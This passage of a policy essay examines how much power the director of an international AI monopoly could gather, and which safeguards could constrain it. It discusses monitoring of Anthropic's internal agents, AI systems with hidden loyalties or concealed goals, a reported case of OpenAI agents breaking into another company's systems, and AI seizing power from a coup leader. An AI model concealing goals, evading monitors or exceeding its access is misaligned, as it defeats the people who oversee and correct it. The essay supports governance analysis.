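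Anthropic, another leading AI developer, has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

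About 30,000 AI agents, meaning copies of the system that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions in one month, so it must have blocked at least 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Anthropic's staff therefore already depend on software to pick out the agents' actions that deserve attention.

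Anthropic reported these figures about itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also acknowledged that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Researchers may be using Claude to do more work, so the 26 per cent does not mean that it has replaced a quarter of them.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, has provided some outside evidence on the pace, though not on that percentage. It studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to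 messier work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. A director in 2026 would therefore still need researchers, though perhaps for less time than governments would want.

### Three ways AI could concentrate power

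In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a very small group might use AI to seize power over a state. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. Their argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons research, so it does not describe what anyone could do in 2026. They identify three risk factors.

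**AI loyal to one leader.** Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. Davidson adds in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that leaders who depend on other people have to offer them a cause they can believe in. AI that simply followed a leader's instructions would remove both restraints. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect this to happen by default, since engineers and the public would want AI to obey the law as well. But they worry that a leader with real authority can make obedience sound reasonable, for instance by arguing that extra restrictions slow down the work. In an international project, somebody, perhaps the director, would also have to decide which law the AI must follow, because international organizations are usually immune from national courts.

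An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly favouring one person. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought also thinks that giving a prominent system a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing would currently be very hard. No one has publicly documented a hidden loyalty outside research. The risk would grow if AI systems replaced those colleagues, or if outside inspectors had much weaker AI than the project they were inspecting.

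**Exclusive access to capabilities.** A few people might have much stronger AI than everyone else. This factor has the most support from present practice, because companies already use new models internally for months before release. A monopoly would go further by design, since nobody outside it would be allowed to build a comparable system. If ordinary staff were also barred from using the most dangerous abilities, only the director and a few aides might have access to them.

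The three factors make each other worse. A director with exclusive access could more easily hide a system's loyalty to them, for example, and a secretly loyal system could conceal its abilities from everyone else. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a project run by a coalition is safer than one run by a single government. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four had to co-operate to do it, the chance would fall to 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴). The calculation assumes that the leaders decide independently, which allies often don't. It also counts only heads of government, but a director who misled them all could make the project autocratic even if none of them wanted that.

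### What governments would still control

A director would have no territory, so the project's data centres would stand in member countries, whose police could enter them and whose armies could defend or seize them. The data centres would also need electricity, cooling water and replacement parts. MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and would give the leaders of all the founding members access to "kill switches" that could shut the data centres down.

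These controls are much stronger than those most executive heads face. The UN could not have stopped Hammarskjöld's operation in the Congo in an afternoon, for example. Cutting off electricity would stop a data centre at once. Refusing to supply new chips would work more slowly, because the project could keep using the ones it has, which may last for years.

Deciding to use a kill switch is the harder problem. Governments would first have to know that something was wrong, and the director might be their main source of information. By then hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the project's AI, so shutting it down would hurt the members as well as the director. If any single member could use the kill switch, each would also have a threat to hold over the others, much like the veto Nikita Khrushchev wanted to give each of his three proposed secretaries-general.

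States would also have to enforce the monopoly's most important rule, the ban on frontier AI development elsewhere. A director could not close a laboratory in another country without help from that country's government. AI that controlled weapons, robots or essential computer systems might eventually make a director less dependent on governments, but only if governments had already given it that control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's main paths to a military coup depend on armies widely using autonomous weapons, or on a project being able to build them quickly and in secret. A director would have far fewer opportunities to take power this way if the international body sold no military systems and its members did not use its AI to design any.

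Rivals might limit a director too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download and run, at four months. A lead that short gives nobody lasting control, but it is the result of competition between developers, which a monopoly is meant to stop. If AI also made research much faster, a four-month lead might amount to a very large gap in capability.

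### Whether the director is the main danger

The government that hosts most of the data centres may be more dangerous than the director. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a private AI company's home government could take it over by force, and they expect governments to intervene if a company becomes extremely powerful. A host government could do the same to an international project. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it had AGI. He would also like to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members. The draft treaty in his appendix mentions neither measure.

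A director would probably lose a dispute with the host country, but if the two worked together, the other members could find them very hard to stop, since the director would control the AI and the host would control the buildings and the soldiers. The nearest precedent is the original Intelsat, where an American company managed the satellites and also cast the American votes.

The AI might also escape everyone's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But if developers cannot reliably keep their systems within instructions, a director could not count on perfectly obedient AI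 either, which makes a personal seizure of power less likely to succeed. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a coup might work for a while, until the AI took power from the person who had staged it.

### Keeping decisions and keys away from the director

Member governments could reserve major decisions for themselves, as they already do with budgets and treaty changes in international organizations. No AI company in 2026, however, needs several governments' approval to train a model. Without these reserved powers, a director could lawfully do almost anything, but the powers offer little protection if the director controls the test results that members rely on when voting. They must also cover decisions to continue training, which MacAskill's list omits. Otherwise a director could keep making the AI more capable, and using it inside the project, without asking the members.

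Multi-party authorization turns a rule into a technical barrier, because a system will not act until several people approve. Since 2010, the organization that co-ordinates internet addresses has required at least three of seven trusted outsiders to take part before its staff can use the master key that protects the address system. AI companies use a milder version. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people must authorize access to its model weights. Both can be employees who answer to the chief executive, so the rule protects better against thieves than against the chief executive. To restrain the director of an AI monopoly, the approvals would have to come from people whom the director could not appoint, promote or dismiss.

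MacAskill suggests splitting custody of the weights, if this is technically feasible, so that two thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. As of 2026, no developer is known to divide its weights among governments. The method would protect a stored model well, but it would be less effective for a model in daily use, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the director's staff would be operating the computer. Members would need control over the data centres as well as the keys.

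### Outside evaluators

Permanent outside evaluators come closest to existing. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that the accord left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

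Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

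OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, gives four organizations separate, limited assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and none of the evaluators can read the internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

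Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. One term he quotes bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, which is better than silence, but readers would learn only that something is missing.

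METR's study of Anthropic suggests evaluators can be useful even with such limits. METR told the public that development was speeding up while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder for others to check. He defended them partly by saying that the details could help competitors go faster, an excuse a monopoly would not have.

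Anthropic compares its voluntary arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But an AI company can end such an arrangement, while a bank cannot remove its inspectors. METR also has no power to stop a training run. A treaty could give evaluators the right to stay and to report to every member without going through the director. It should also specify how they are paid. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

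### Logs, short terms and staff who report abuse

Members could also insist on seeing logs of who used the AI, for what, and with how much computing power. A director could not easily use thousands of agents for a private purpose if nine governments could see them working. Forethought recommends sharing such information with several trusted outsiders. Companies keep such logs, and Anthropic has published totals from its own, but no company gives several governments continuous access. The main difficulty is volume. Nobody can read a billion decisions a month, so members would need AI to search the logs, and if they used the director's AI, they would be relying on the system they meant to check. They might do better with several older models from different makers, even if those were less capable.

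Given how quickly Claude has taken over work at Anthropic, even the four-year term in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would be long. A one-year term would suit the technology better, but the director would have little time to learn the job and more reason to please whoever controlled reappointment. Setting a fixed term and making the director easy to dismiss seems more useful, as long as a deputy chosen by the members already holds working credentials.

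Staff who report abuse may be the cheapest safeguard while the organization still employs many people. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it probably would not cover an international organization with immunity from national courts. Such an organization would need its own rules to protect them and an outside tribunal to hear their cases. José Bustani's case shows that a tribunal may take more than a year to rule and may award only money.

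A dispute at OpenAI in October shows how easily staff could be deterred from speaking up. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. It is hard for outsiders to judge who is right. But Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and a director would benefit from that fear whether or not the dismissals were fair. Staff objections also become a weaker safeguard as AI replaces the people who might object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that employees should keep some influence even after AI can do their jobs, and that AI systems should alert outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup.

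### A weak, a middling and a strong director

How much power a director would gather depends on how many of these conditions hold at once. The table compares three cases in which the same treaty gives the director the same formal powers.

| | Weak director | Middling director | Strong director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | People do or check most of it | AI does most of it, and people supervise | AI does nearly all of it on the director's instructions |
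| Money | Members pay every year | Sales cover running costs, and members pay for expansion | Sales cover everything |
| Use of the best AI | Members' own experts have it too | Staff and evaluators have it | Only the director and a few aides have it |
| Weights and power supply | Members control both | Members control both but rely on the director's warnings | Members cannot use their controls without the director's help |
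| Nearest rival | A few months behind | A year or more behind | Nobody close |
| What the director can do | Run the laboratory and make proposals | Choose research priorities, frame test results and delay unwelcome decisions | Ignore the board |
| How members can remove the director | By an ordinary vote | By a vote, after preparing a successor | By force, if at all |

A weak director would resemble the head of CERN and would have to rely on persuasion for anything beyond routine work. A middling director would have both McNamara's independent income and Mohamed ElBaradei's position as the main source of facts. No executive head has had both on this scale. Members could still win a serious confrontation, but they might put it off for too long.

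The strong director has no real precedent, and several safeguards would have to fail together to produce one. Suppose there are four such failures: the AI obeys only the director, outsiders have no access, no rival is close, and members cannot shut the project down. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴). But they are unlikely to be independent, since a director who achieved one could use it to bring about the others. If the first failure raised the chance of each of the other three to 70 per cent, the chance of all four would be about 10 per cent (0.3 × 0.7³). These numbers are invented, but they show that preventing the first failure matters more than making each later one slightly less likely.

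Evidence from 2026 suggests that if an AI monopoly opened now, its director would have little to moderate power. AI could already do much of the work, but the director would still need skilled people, enormous investment and the consent of the countries hosting the computers. A powerful director would need AI that can run research without human help, and nobody has shown that such AI exists. If it arrived during a director's term, someone whom governments had appointed to a weak office could become powerful without any change to the treaty.
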